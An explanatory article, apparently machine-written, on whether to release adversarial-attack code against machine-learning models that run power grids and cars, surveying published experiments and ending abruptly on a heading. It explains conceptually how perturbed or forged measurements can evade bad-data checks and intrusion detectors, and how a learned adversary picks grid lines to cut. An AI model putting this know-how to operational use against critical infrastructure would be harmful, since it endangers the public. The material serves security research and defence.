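# Releasing attack code for machine-learning systems that run physical equipment: its use in security testing and the risk of misuse

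## What attack code for physical machine-learning systems is, and why its release is disputed

Attack code is software that carries out an attack on a computer system. When the target is a machine-learning model, the code usually calculates a small change to the model's input that makes it produce a wrong answer. Researchers write such code to show that a weakness exists and to measure how serious it is. Many then put it online with their paper, where anyone can download it.

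Whether researchers should release attack code is a harder question when the model's output affects physical equipment, as in a power grid, a vehicle or a chemical plant. A grid company that relies on a false forecast may start too few power stations. The operator of a physical machine-learning system, meaning the organisation that runs it, has good reason to try known attacks on its own models, and published code makes that easier. The same code may also save an intruder work. Electricity grids are a useful case because grid operators have described in some detail where they use machine learning, and researchers have attacked several of those uses in simulation.

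### Where machine learning sits in a grid

Operational technology is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes. Engineers often sort it into layers with the Purdue Model, which runs from sensors and switches at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight other agencies, gives examples of AI at each level. Predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, close to the equipment, and large language models at levels 4 and 5. Some local controllers already run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance load.

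Load forecasting is the best-established use of machine learning in power grids. A load forecast predicts how much electricity customers will draw over the coming hours or days, and the grid operator uses it to decide which power stations to start and how much each should produce. *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*, a slide deck from the New England grid operator ISO-NE, calls load forecasting the most successful application of machine learning in grid operations. *AI in Power Systems*, a brief from the Australian market operator AEMO, reports that six system operators from Australia, Europe and the United States shared their experiences in September 2024, and that most were exploring machine learning for operational forecasting.

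A control centre also has to work out the current state of the grid from sensors spread over a wide area, and some of their measurements are noisy or wrong. State estimation calculates the voltages and phase angles that best fit the measurements, while bad-data detection flags those that do not fit. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes neural networks that do the estimating, and others that detect intrusion by classifying measurements as normal or tampered with. Fooling an intrusion detector helps an attacker hide whatever else they are doing.

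The most direct use is advising on, or controlling, which lines are in service and how they connect at substations. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studies agents for this task, which are programs that learn by trial and reward to choose the next switching action. One of the test grids, a standard model with 118 connection points, has about 3.88 × 10<sup>76</sup> possible layouts, which helps explain why engineers would like a learned shortcut. The agents come from Learning to Run a Power Network, a research competition that also interests grid operators. In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020), Omnes, Marot and Donnot, all at the French grid operator RTE, built an artificial opponent and used it to test agents that competitors had submitted.

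These uses are at very different stages. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, describes its own work in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). It has machine-learning tools that forecast the charge held in batteries and the demand of very large flexible customers, from two hours to a week ahead. It is developing a tool to find anomalies in market prices, and lists faster real-time optimisation of the grid only as a possible use. ERCOT writes that adoption has been slow, partly because people find the models' outputs hard to interpret. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a brochure from CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, also describes tools that support the decisions of control-room staff. An attack on a load forecaster therefore targets a kind of model that operators already use, while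 the switching agents that Pan and colleagues and the RTE team attacked run in a simulator.

### What an adversarial attack is

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's inputs, training data or surroundings that makes the model fail. Changing the training data is called poisoning. Pan and colleagues change the surroundings by having an adversary disconnect power lines in the simulated grid, and the agent must deal with the loss.

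Most of the research concerns changes to inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines an adversarial example as an input with a small, intentionally worst-case change that leads the model to a confident wrong answer. The change is worst-case because the attacker chooses its parts so that their effects on the model's output add up. Random errors of the same size tend to cancel out because some raise the output and others lower it.

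The standard form of the problem puts a limit, ε (epsilon), on how far each input may move, and asks for the change within that limit that most increases the model's error:

$$\max_{r}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+r),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |r_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every input } i$$

Here *x* is the list of true inputs, *r* the change that the attacker adds, *f* the model with its learned parameters θ, *y* the correct answer and ℒ a measure of error. The attacker adjusts the inputs to increase the error, whereas training the forecaster adjusts the parameters to reduce it (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*).

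The limit ε represents the largest change that would escape notice. For images, Goodfellow and colleagues start from the precision of the sensor, since a change smaller than one step of an 8-bit pixel should make no difference. For a grid, the natural starting point is the largest change that the operator's own checks would let through. Researchers sometimes limit the number of altered inputs instead, which works for images because a single changed pixel is easy to overlook. It works poorly for grids because a single reading far out of line with its neighbours breaks the physical laws that connect them, and a routine check will probably catch it.

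Suppose a forecaster multiplies three readings by fixed weights of 0.9, 0.6 and −0.5, then adds the results. If each reading is 1,000 MW, the forecast is 900 + 600 − 500 = 1,000 MW. Let ε be 20 MW, which is 2% of each reading.

| Reading | Weight | Effect on forecast if every reading rises 20 MW | Effect if each moves in the direction of its weight's sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | +18 MW | +18 MW (reading up) |
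| Second | 0.6 | +12 MW | +12 MW (reading up) |
| Third | −0.5 | −10 MW | +10 MW (reading down) |
| **Total** | | **+20 MW** | **+40 MW** |

Raising all three readings by 2% raises the forecast by 2%, about what a badly calibrated set of meters might do. Choosing the direction of each change separately doubles the error to 40 MW, although no reading has moved any further. This is the largest increase possible within the limit, because every reading has already moved the full 20 MW in the direction that raises the forecast. Reversing all three changes lowers the forecast by 40 MW.

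For any linear model of this kind, the largest possible shift is ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, here 20 × 2.0. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this sum grows with the number of inputs while the limit on each input's change stays fixed, so a model with hundreds of inputs can go badly wrong even when the change to each one is trivial. A working load forecaster has many inputs because it uses many hours of past load and weather.

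Real forecasters are seldom linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave almost linearly over short distances, and that this is the main reason they are vulnerable to these attacks. Their fast gradient sign method applies the rule from the table. It calculates how steeply the error rises or falls with each input at the current point, keeps only the sign of each slope, and moves every input by ε in that direction.

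All this assumes that the attacker can see the weights. An attack that uses knowledge of the model's internals is called a white-box attack, and one that doesn't is called a black-box attack. Partial knowledge can still help. In the example, an attacker who knew only that the first two weights were positive, and left the third reading alone, would shift the forecast by 30 MW. Chen and colleagues consider two routes for a black-box attacker. The attacker can train a substitute model on similar data and build the attack against that, or send the real model a limited number of altered inputs and learn from its outputs. The first route depends on transfer, which means that an attack built against one model also works on another.

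Pan and colleagues concede that the white-box setting may be unrealistic for an attacker, and treat it as an upper bound on what one could do. It is the normal setting for an operator, who can usually inspect its own model. Besides testing, an operator can use attack code for adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks so that it withstands them better. This requires a working attack during training. Pan and colleagues first train an adversary, then hold it fixed and continue training the grid agent while the adversary disconnects power lines.

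### Exploits, and the problem of reaching the inputs

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in ordinary software or in a device, such as a controller that accepts commands without checking who sent them. The vendor can usually correct the flaw and ship a patch. With an adversarial attack, there may be no faulty line of code to correct, because the attack depends on the shape of a function that the model learned from data. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) leaves open what the equivalent of patching would be for an AI system.

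An adversarial attack on a power grid usually requires something like an exploit first. The forecaster in the example goes wrong only if somebody alters three readings on their way from the meters to the model, and calculating those changes doesn't give an attacker the access to make them. Zhang and colleagues say that an attacker must first exploit weaknesses in sensors, communication networks, substations or control centres. Even the list of inputs that a grid model takes may be confidential. A vehicle's camera is a much easier target in this respect because it takes its input from a public street.

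An intruder who has got that far may also have cruder ways to cause harm. Those who attacked the Ukrainian grid opened breakers at substations without having to fool a model. An adversarial attack could be harder to notice, because the harmful decision comes from the operator's own software, working on data that look normal.

Some inputs, however, come from outside the operator's network. Load forecasters need temperatures, which operators mostly get from external weather services. In Chen and colleagues' attack, the attacker alters only the temperatures, not the operator's own measurements. In one of their two black-box cases, the attacker also holds a set of past load records, which may differ from the operator's. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) states that temperature data are easier for an attacker to alter than the data behind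 state estimation or the clearing of the electricity market. The attacker still has to tamper with the weather service or the connection to it. Zhang and colleagues note, of similar attacks on renewable-energy forecasts, that weather predictions are usually public, so a false one is easy to spot if anybody compares it with another source.

The two kinds of attack work in sequence, so the term "attack code" has to cover both. CISA likewise tells defenders that AI systems still have traditional cybersecurity risks and that traditional measures, such as access control and encryption, still apply. A researcher who releases only the code that fools the model has released one stage of an attack on a grid, which for most inputs is the later stage.

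### From a finding to a packaged tool

Brundage and colleagues describe degrees of release, from a vague description of a result, through pseudocode, to source code with trained models and tutorials. The more is released, the less skill another person needs to reproduce the result. For attacks on models, it helps to split this range into five steps.

Researchers can publish an attack in several forms, starting with the finding, for instance that small changes to temperature data can push a load forecast in a chosen direction. The method gives the optimisation problem and a way of solving it. Pseudo-code sets out the operations in order without committing to a programming language. Research code is published with a paper to reproduce its experiments, and it often works with only one dataset or simulator. Chen and colleagues released research code for their forecasting models, attacks and electricity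 market simulation "as a package for evaluating load forecasting robustness and security".

A packaged tool is attack code prepared for people who did not write it. The software library CleverHans is an early example. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) presents the fast gradient sign method as a single function. The user sets ε and can have the function keep the altered inputs within their valid range.

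Each step saves work for a tester, meaning somebody who attacks a system with the operator's permission, and for an attacker.

| What is public | What it saves a tester | What it saves an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Discovering that this kind of model needs testing | Searching for a weak point; the finding shows that effort may pay |
| Method | The research needed to devise a test | The research needed to devise an attack |
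| Pseudo-code | Working out the order of operations and the details that the prose left vague | The same |
| Research code | Writing and debugging the attack; the published results also show whether it runs correctly | Writing and debugging the attack, though not fitting it to the target |
| Packaged tool | Specialist knowledge of the method; the tester can rerun many attacks whenever the model changes | Specialist knowledge of the method, though not access to the target's inputs |

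The two right-hand columns are nearly the same, which is why the release of attack code is disputed, but operators and attackers have different work left to do once they have it. An operator already has the model, the data and lawful access to both, so with a packaged tool it mainly has to run the tests and decide what to do about the results. An attacker with the same tool still needs a way to reach the inputs, and usually a substitute model because they cannot see the original.

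For grid models this favours release, but only if operators run the tests. ERCOT writes that it has historically hired for experience with power systems, and that not many of its staff are prepared to develop and use machine-learning software. A company in that position may get little from research code that it would first have to adapt. It could get much more from a packaged tool, but so could an attacker with equally little training. Both the benefit and the risk may well rise fastest when research code is turned into a packaged tool.

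The steps are also less distinct in practice. Brundage and colleagues note that many groups publish source code but leave out the settings that make it work well. Such a release looks like research code but is little more useful than pseudo-code. Conversely, a reader with only pseudo-code may ask an AI coding assistant to write the rest.

### The two positions

Some argue that secrecy protects nobody and that defenders are the ones short of time. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) take this position on research into attacks against language models. They report that the wider cybersecurity community has largely rejected "security through obscurity", which means protecting a system by hiding how it works or fails. Such secrets are hard to keep, give a false sense of safety, and conflict with the openness that science depends on.

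Lent and colleagues also argue that withholding attack code may help attackers, who can take advantage of the delay while defenders rebuild it. Attackers have strong incentives to turn a newly announced weakness into a usable attack. Defenders are busy sorting through alerts, responding to incidents and keeping systems running, and can rarely stop to build a test from a description in a paper. Lent and colleagues therefore think full public disclosure should normally include the code, but they also press for coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell those who can fix a flaw before telling the public.

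Opponents of release argue that ready-made code lets more people carry out attacks. Brundage and colleagues make this argument about AI research in general. They write that sharing everything by default "increases the power of tools available to malicious actors", and that the less a researcher shares, the more skill and computing power others need to recreate the capability. On this view, many people who might like to cause harm can't do the technical work, and a working program removes that obstacle.

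"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) proposes studying risk assessment before publication, possibly followed by delay or by gated release, in which the researcher gives the code only to people whose identity and purpose have been checked. It acknowledges that withholding code slows research and hinders legitimate users, and that openness can have value for security testing. It names adversarial machine learning as a candidate for such assessment, but leaves open whether this would be premature "before AI systems are more widely used in critical systems". That reservation is weaker now than in 2018, because ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has since described its forecasting tools and nine government agencies have issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology.

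Both sides accept that released attack code saves work for testers and attackers. They disagree about whether defenders' lack of time matters more than attackers' lack of skill. This is largely a factual question on which records of misuse are direct evidence, and the answer can differ between systems. Neither side was writing specifically about grids, where an attacker may instead lack access to the measurements. Grid operators also cannot count on a vendor patch, the usual remedy after a flaw in ordinary software is disclosed. If the weakness lies in what a forecasting model learned from its data, someone may have to retrain the model, test it again and persuade the control room to trust it.

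## Judging whether an attack would work outside the laboratory

The argument over attackers' skill and defenders' time matters only for code that would do something to a working system. Anyone deciding whether to release an attack therefore has to estimate what it would do outside the dataset or simulator where they built it. Four questions settle most of this:

1. Which data must the attacker read, which must they change, and how quickly?
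2. What must they know about the model?
3. Do the altered data obey physical laws and pass the checks that the operator already runs?
4. Does the model's wrong answer change what the equipment does, or does a person or a protection device catch it first?

An attack has to get past all four. Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek (2025) complain in *Penetrating the Power Grid* that many studies assume a threat and report its impact but give little thought to whether anyone could carry it out.

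### Access to the data

Voltage stability assessment predicts whether a grid's voltages will recover after a fault such as a short circuit. Physics simulations predict this well but usually run slower than events on the grid, so researchers train neural networks to make the prediction immediately. In *Understanding Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Smart Grid*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2021) tried six attacks on such a network in a simulation of the New England grid with 39 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. The network takes one second of voltage readings from every bus, 3,900 numbers in all, and classifies the grid as "stable" or "unstable".

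The network was right about 99.5% of the time on unaltered data. Song and colleagues then allowed each reading to change by up to 20% of the normal voltage. Random changes within that limit left accuracy at 99.3%, while changes made with the fast gradient sign method cut it to 45.4%.

That result assumes control of all 39 buses. The same method left accuracy at 84.2% with 15 buses and lowered it to 45.5% with 20. Most of the other attacks also needed at least 20 buses, so Song and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that an attacker needs to control half the buses. An intruder inside the control centre could alter every reading at once, but would do better to change the stability verdict directly. Any other attacker would have to break into many communication links or disturb many sensors with electromagnetic interference.

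Timing also rules out four of the six attacks, which calculate a new change for each case. The attacker must collect the full second of readings from every bus, work out the change, and substitute the altered data before the originals reach the control centre. The other two, called universal attacks, use changes prepared without seeing the live readings. With 20 to 25 buses, they reduced accuracy to between 50% and 63%. Song and colleagues rate only the universal attacks as credible as false data injection, a well-studied attack in which an intruder feeds false measurements to the grid's computers.

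They also ruled out some attacks because the voltage changes were too large. An attack limited to 25 buses or fewer needed average changes of 27% to 212% of normal voltage to succeed every time. But they did not test whether any altered voltages would pass an operator's checks for bad data. Their 20% limit on changes is also generous, since they count a voltage as recovered only when it is within 10% of normal. *QSTAformer* (2025), which attacks a similar model, keeps its changes between 1% and 5% and describes them as within normal sensor error.

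This leaves a universal attack on about half the buses, which requires large changes that nobody has shown would go unnoticed. Adversarial training stopped it in the same simulation. A later journal version, *On Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Learning-Based Grid Voltage Stability Assessment*, adds that this training fails against some of the attacks that need live readings.

### Knowledge of the model

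Keeping the model secret gave little protection against the fast gradient sign attack in these experiments. When Song and colleagues built the attack on a substitute network and used it against the target, the target's accuracy with 20 buses fell to 56.7%. Two of the other attacks did not transfer well. The test favored the attacker, however, because the substitute had the same design and training data as the target.

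*GAN-GRID* (Efatinasab, Azadi and colleagues, 2024) claims that an attack can work with far less. An attacker who sees only the output of a stability model, with no data and no other knowledge of the model, can reportedly produce data that the model classifies as stable 99% of the time. The attack, whose code is public, trains a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into fake measurements. The attacker submits these measurements to the model and uses its output to adjust the generator until the model classifies them as stable.

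The claim is fair as far as the model's internals go, but the attack has other requirements. The generator needed about 60 batches of fake data against a recurrent neural network and about 20 against XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees. The stability model in the simulation takes in new data every 16 seconds, so training lasted roughly 16 minutes and 6 minutes respectively. Throughout that time, the attacker has to inject data into the grid's live stream and read the model's verdicts, which are meant for the control room. The first batches are little better than noise, and the experiment had no operator or alarm that might have reacted to them. Efatinasab and colleagues also accept that the attacker may know which quantities the model uses.

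The target was also easy to attack. The dataset comes from a simulated grid with four nodes, and its 12 inputs include each participant's reaction time and price sensitivity, which are simulation settings rather than readings a meter would send. Random noise, with up to 50 tries per case, cut XGBoost's accuracy from 0.994 to 0.038, almost as low as GAN-GRID's 0.01.

GAN-GRID appears much stronger against the recurrent network than the standard white-box attacks, which left accuracy at about 0.38, but those attacks had to stay within a set distance of a real case, while GAN-GRID's generator could produce any values. The generated values are visibly lower than the real ones. The 99% figure is the rate at which a model accepts generated data when no other check is applied.

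*HKD-ACPA* (2026) describes a newer attack that needs no live queries to the detector. It assumes the attacker has local measurements and a record of the detector's past outputs. The attack would be harder to notice without the queries, but someone would first have to steal the record.

### Physical laws and existing checks

Measurements on a power grid must be consistent with one another. Suppose one meter shows 100 MW flowing into a substation and two others show 60 MW and 40 MW flowing out. If each reading can be changed by at most 2 MW, the fast gradient sign method might raise the first and lower the other two, giving 102 MW in and 96 MW out. A routine check will detect the 6 MW discrepancy. The readings stay consistent only if the change to the first equals the sum of the changes to the other two.

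State estimation applies the same test to the whole grid. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, set out the standard simplified form:

$$z = Hx + e, \qquad \text{alarm if } \lVert z - H\hat{x}\rVert > \eta$$

Here *z* is the list of measurements, *x* the true state of the grid, *H* the equations that connect the two, *e* the meter noise, *x̂* the estimated state and η the largest misfit that the bad-data check allows. False data pass the check if the changes to the measurements equal *Hc* for some shift *c* in the state, because the altered measurements then describe a different but possible state of the grid. One of Hoque and colleagues' test grids has 72 measurements and 27 unknowns, so an attacker who wants to leave the misfit unchanged can choose only 27 numbers freely.

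The equations in *H* are an approximation. Operators' estimators use the full nonlinear equations and usually reject false data built on the simplified ones. An attacker who has the full equations and the grid's current layout can still build false data that the estimators accept. Hoque and colleagues call complete and current knowledge of the layout the strongest assumption an attack can depend on. They add that research on these attacks usually assumes it, although the knowledge is difficult to get.

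An adversarial attack on a detector has to fit inside this smaller space and still fool the model. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) concludes that simply applying methods from image recognition is not effective, and that an attack cannot be both highly effective and stealthy. An attacker may still be able to give up some of one for more of the other. In *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) simulate attacks that hide false data from both the bad-data check and a learned detector. Replacing the single detector with a varied pool of models allowed them to detect these attacks with up to 94.2% accuracy.

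Neural networks can also forge a complete set of measurements from past records, without the grid's equations. In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) tested three such attacks on simulated grids of 14 and 118 buses. The standard check, which flags only data that fit the grid's equations too poorly, caught at most 5% of the forgeries. The forged data fitted the equations too well, because the networks learn the regular patterns in the records but cannot reproduce the random noise of real meters. When Liu and colleagues changed the check to also flag data that fit too closely, it caught up to 99%, with about as many false alarms as before. They did not test attackers who adapt to the new check, and adding noise back would be an obvious thing to try. Still, an operator could make this change with data it already has,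 so a releaser's estimate of what an attack can do may be out of date soon after publication.

### Changing a dataset and changing the world

For most models, software first reduces network traffic or sensor signals to a list of numbers, called features, which the model takes as input. A feature-space attack edits these numbers directly, while a problem-space attack changes the real object, such as the packets sent over a network, so that the software calculates the numbers the attacker wants. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) formalised the distinction, with malicious software as a main example. It uses the term "side-effect features" for the further changes that result from altering a real object while keeping it working.

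The features that Hoque and colleagues calculate from network traffic include the number of packets in each half-second, their average length and their total length. An attack that adjusts each feature separately might change 10 packets averaging 100 bytes and totalling 1,000 bytes to 11 packets averaging 97 bytes and totalling 1,030 bytes. These values may well fool the model, but no real traffic could produce them, because 11 packets averaging 97 bytes total 1,067 bytes.

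Mutua and colleagues set out to attack a grid's intrusion detection realistically. They list five things an attacker may have: the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the model, feedback from the model, and the ability to alter real traffic or only features. Their attacker is an insider with administrator rights who knows the features and can collect similar data by watching the network, but does not know which model the defender uses. The data come from a testbed with two generators and four relays that open and close breakers. Of the 128 features in each case, 116 are electrical measurements and 12 come from control-room logs.

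Half the data went to the defender and half to the attacker, who trained substitute models and built attacks on them with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public software package. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which changes the features that matter most to the model's output.

| Accuracy of the defender's model | Random forest | XGBoost | Naive Bayes |
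|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.7% | 94.6% | 57.4% |
| Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.001 | 82.7% | 92.4% | 55.3% |
| Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.05 | 78.4% | 88.0% | 52.9% |
| Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.45 | 68.0% | 72.0% | 32.1% |
| Saliency map | 64.2% | 70.9% | 29.3% |

The attacks transfer, but small changes lower each model's score by only two to seven points, and the naive Bayes model was hardly better than guessing even before the attack. Large changes lower the scores much more, but they are also the ones an operator would be most likely to see.

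Mutua and colleagues ran their experiments by changing rows in a dataset, although they describe their approach as working on traffic and respecting its constraints. In one of their examples, the four relays report frequencies between 59.984 and 59.988 Hz before the attack, and between 60.059 and 60.468 Hz after the gentlest version of the saliency map attack. This makes the spread about a hundred times wider, but relays on one connected grid should show almost the same frequency, except briefly during a disturbance. A stronger version changes only the reported frequency, but Mutua and colleagues take the resulting readings of around 62.5 Hz as a sign that the attack could damage equipment. Readings that far from 60 Hz would also attract attention.

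Two of Hoque and colleagues' feature-space attacks cut a detector's F1 score, on which 1 is perfect, to 0.67 and 0.34. The researchers label both infeasible as realistic manipulations of a grid. They then searched only physically possible changes on a simulated 14-bus grid and found the same pattern of weakness. An unrealistic attack can therefore reveal a real flaw, but its success rate is a poor measure of how easily anyone could exploit that flaw.

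One detector, tested on real traffic in IEC-104, a protocol that control centres use to communicate with substations, used only the structure and timing of messages. It caught 87% to 98% of attacks that disturbed the structure, but only 11% to 35% of those that changed the values inside the messages. An intruder who falsifies values can therefore get past such a detector most of the time without any adversarial attack, so releasing code to evade it would add little to the danger.

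### From a wrong answer to the equipment

Fooling an intrusion detector only hides another attack, which still has to work. Fooling a stability model could affect the equipment more directly. Song and colleagues note that a false "stable" result could delay the isolation of a fault and that a false "unstable" result could cut off customers unnecessarily. However, their experiment and those of Mutua and colleagues and Efatinasab and colleagues stop at the model's output and do not test how an operator or a protective relay would respond.

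The evidence is better for cars because researchers can borrow one and test the whole product. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks that use stickers to hide a road sign from a camera. They built each attack separately on two public models and tried it on four recent cars from leading brands, using stop signs, 25 mph signs or both, depending on what the car could recognise. They tested each of the 30 resulting combinations three times.

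Two of the 30 worked, or 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when they transferred the attacks between models. Both successful attacks targeted the stop-sign function of the same car and worked on all three runs.

Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory of signs is one likely cause of the failures. In three of the four cars, a sign shown for one second stayed in the system for at least a minute, until the car had driven past the place where it had stood. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could register it. If the attack succeeds at each of *m* such moments with probability *p*, the sign stays hidden with probability *p<sup>m</sup>*. An attack that makes the car see a false sign needs to succeed only once, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*<sup>m</sup>*. For *p* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, these probabilities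 are 3% and 97%. Accounting for memory lowers the success rate of one published hiding attack in the white-box setting from 56.8% to 6.6%. Memory therefore protects a car against attacks that hide signs but exposes it to false ones, although Wang and colleagues calculated the second effect from academic models and did not test it on the cars.

Memory cannot fully explain the results, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed had it. The tests also ran at 5 mph for safety. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, against less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so a car with memory had many more chances to register the sign than it would on a road. No code was public for the three attacks, so Wang and colleagues had to rebuild them with help from the original researchers. Two of the rebuilt versions came close to the published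 success rates and the third did better, so faulty copies are unlikely to explain why attacks failed.

Recent hardware experiments on power grids include no equally direct test. Most of them use a hardware-in-the-loop testbed, which connects real devices or communication protocols to a grid simulated in real time. *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (2026) uses one to send false data to the automatic control of generators. Its code is public, but the controller it attacks is conventional, not a learned model. Other experiments test learned defences. In *ROAM* (2026), a trained agent keeps reshuffling the identities of sensors, which neutralised 290 of 342 attacked data frames. *An AI-Based Supervisory Measurement Integrity Validation Layer for Cyber-Resilient AC/DC Protection* (2026) reports that a model can check measurements for a protective relay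 in about 1.2 milliseconds, fast enough not to delay the relay.

These results show that learned models can run at the speed of grid equipment. They are weaker evidence about whether an attack computed to fool such a model would succeed, because the grid in these tests is still simulated. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025) describes such tests as having limited value for judging robustness unless they include recordings of real faults.

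### What an unrealistic attack is worth

Code that fails on real systems is less dangerous to release, but it is also a poorer test. An operator who runs a feature-space attack and sees accuracy fall from 95% to 72% cannot tell whether the model is weak or the attack used inputs that could not occur in practice. Mutua and colleagues warn that unrealistic scenarios can draw defenders' resources towards hypothetical problems. A good result is easier to interpret, because a model that withstands every change within some limit also withstands the realistic changes within that limit. However, real changes may exceed the limit because of their side effects.

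Averages can also mislead someone deciding whether to release attack code. In Wang and colleagues' study, the average success rate was 6.67%, but an attack worked every time on one car model. That decision should rest on the worst case found in testing. Wang and colleagues reported their results to the manufacturers and did not name the vulnerable model.

More realistic attack code is more useful to both testers and attackers, though not always equally. A realistic attack on a power grid requires the network's equations and current layout, which the operator has but an attacker usually has to steal. Researchers could release code that requires users to supply this information, which would be easy for a tester. This advantage over attackers is not permanent, since Song and colleagues expect a patient intruder to obtain fixed information of this kind, for instance by deceiving employees. Testers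 have no such advantage with stop-sign stickers, because attackers can design the stickers using public models.

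## What operators gain from released code and lose without it

An operator that wants to test its own models may still lack a good attack. The best measurements of what such an attack adds come from Learning to Run a Power Network, a research competition for agents that switch power lines. It ran every year from 2019 to 2023, according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), and began on a grid of 14 buses. Its simulator, Grid2Op, is open-source. *External Contributions*, a documentation page for the competition's example agents (L2RPN Baselines), links to the code of several leading entries, though the project does not maintain that code. Researchers could therefore attack some of the winners without asking for a copy.

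### Learning which line to cut

Pan and colleagues attacked three of these agents: KAIST and PARL, which each won a competition in 2020, and NANYANG, which came third in one of them. Their adversary is a second program that also learns by trial and reward. It sees the whole state of the simulated grid, including the layout, the generators' output and the flow on each line, and chooses a line to disconnect. If θ stands for the agent's parameters, θ′ for the adversary's, and *J* for the total reward the agent can expect, the adversary looks for

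$$\min_{\theta'} J(\theta,\theta')$$

while θ stays fixed. The agent earns reward for every step in which the grid stays up, and earns more when energy losses and changes to generator output are small. The adversary therefore does best by causing an early blackout.

Pan and colleagues limited what the adversary could do. It could cut a line only once every 50 five-minute steps, or about every four hours. It could cut only about a sixth of the lines, or roughly ten of the 59 on the larger test grids. They also excluded lines whose loss would cause an immediate blackout, so the agent always had some chance to respond.

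They compared this adversary with two simpler ones. The first cuts an allowed line at random. The second, from the team at RTE, the French grid operator, also chooses at random but favours heavily loaded lines. A run lasts at most 864 steps, or three days. The table gives the average number of steps before a blackout, with the average reward in brackets.

| Attacker | KAIST, 14-bus grid | KAIST, larger grid | PARL, larger grid |
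|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 (73.8) | 738 (41.2) | 864 (772.9) |
| Random line | 343 (19.0) | 55 (−67.6) | 104 (94.7) |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | 322 (18.9) | 44 (−69.7) | 155 (139.9) |
| Learned | 160 (−15.4) | 35 (−80.8) | 7 (6.0) |

The KAIST rewards range from −100 to 100, where 0 is the score of a program that does nothing and faces no attack. The PARL rewards are in thousands and have no such scale. The three columns also come from three different grids, so readers can't use them to tell which agent is more robust.

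On the larger grids, the learned attack shortened the runs by 95% and 99%, in most runs with only one cut. But random cuts alone shortened the KAIST agent's runs from 738 steps to 55, so most of that damage required no learning, and anyone with the simulator could have found the weakness. The PARL agent, by contrast, survived random cuts for 104 steps (nearly nine hours) but the learned attack for only 7 (35 minutes), so a tester with only the random attacker would have missed most of its weakness.

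An attacker who could open breakers at will would already be deep inside the operator's network, so these results are better evidence about the agents than about the likelihood of a blackout. Operators can use them to identify which line losses the agent can't handle.

### Whether hiding the agent protects it

Pan and colleagues then tried each adversary on agents that were not used in its training. This time they included a simple example agent, D3QN, and took the worst of three attempts. The figures are again the number of steps before a blackout.

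| Adversary trained against | Attack on KAIST | Attack on NANYANG | Attack on D3QN |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no attack) | 790 | 451 | 128 |
| KAIST | 18 | 98 | 27 |
| NANYANG | 118 | 186 | 27 |
| D3QN | 444 | 409 | 25 |

The adversary trained against KAIST ended NANYANG's runs after 98 steps, sooner than the adversary trained against NANYANG itself did. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the adversary learning which lines are critical, which depends more on the grid than on the agent. They infer that hiding an agent's code or protecting its training algorithm is not a sufficient defence for an operator.

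The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. D3QN was close to failing without any attack, so its column adds little. The experiment also had no random attacker for comparison. In the earlier test on the larger grid, random cuts stopped the KAIST agent after 55 steps. If the two tests are comparable and the agent's unattacked runs were about as long in both, the adversaries trained against NANYANG and D3QN harmed KAIST less than random cuts would have. Only the adversary trained against the strongest agent was clearly dangerous to other agents.

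The inference is still reasonable. The KAIST agent's code is public, so an attacker with access to the right grid model would have a strong substitute to train against, even if an operator kept its own agent secret. The random attacker caused early blackouts without using any knowledge of the agent, so secrecy can't protect against it.

Keeping details of the grid secret might hinder an attacker, because an outsider would first need a model of the operator's network. Pan and colleagues trained every adversary by trial and error on the same simulated grid as its target. They did not test an adversary trained on a wrong or outdated grid, so it is unclear how accurate an outsider's model would have to be.

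The same table shows a more ordinary use for attack code, choosing between products. KAIST looks far better than NANYANG without an attack, but it earned less reward than NANYANG against the adversaries trained on KAIST and on D3QN. An operator that compared the two only under normal conditions would not see this reversal. NANYANG may have done better against those adversaries because it combines two agents and uses whichever has the better expected result in the current state.

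### Training against the attack

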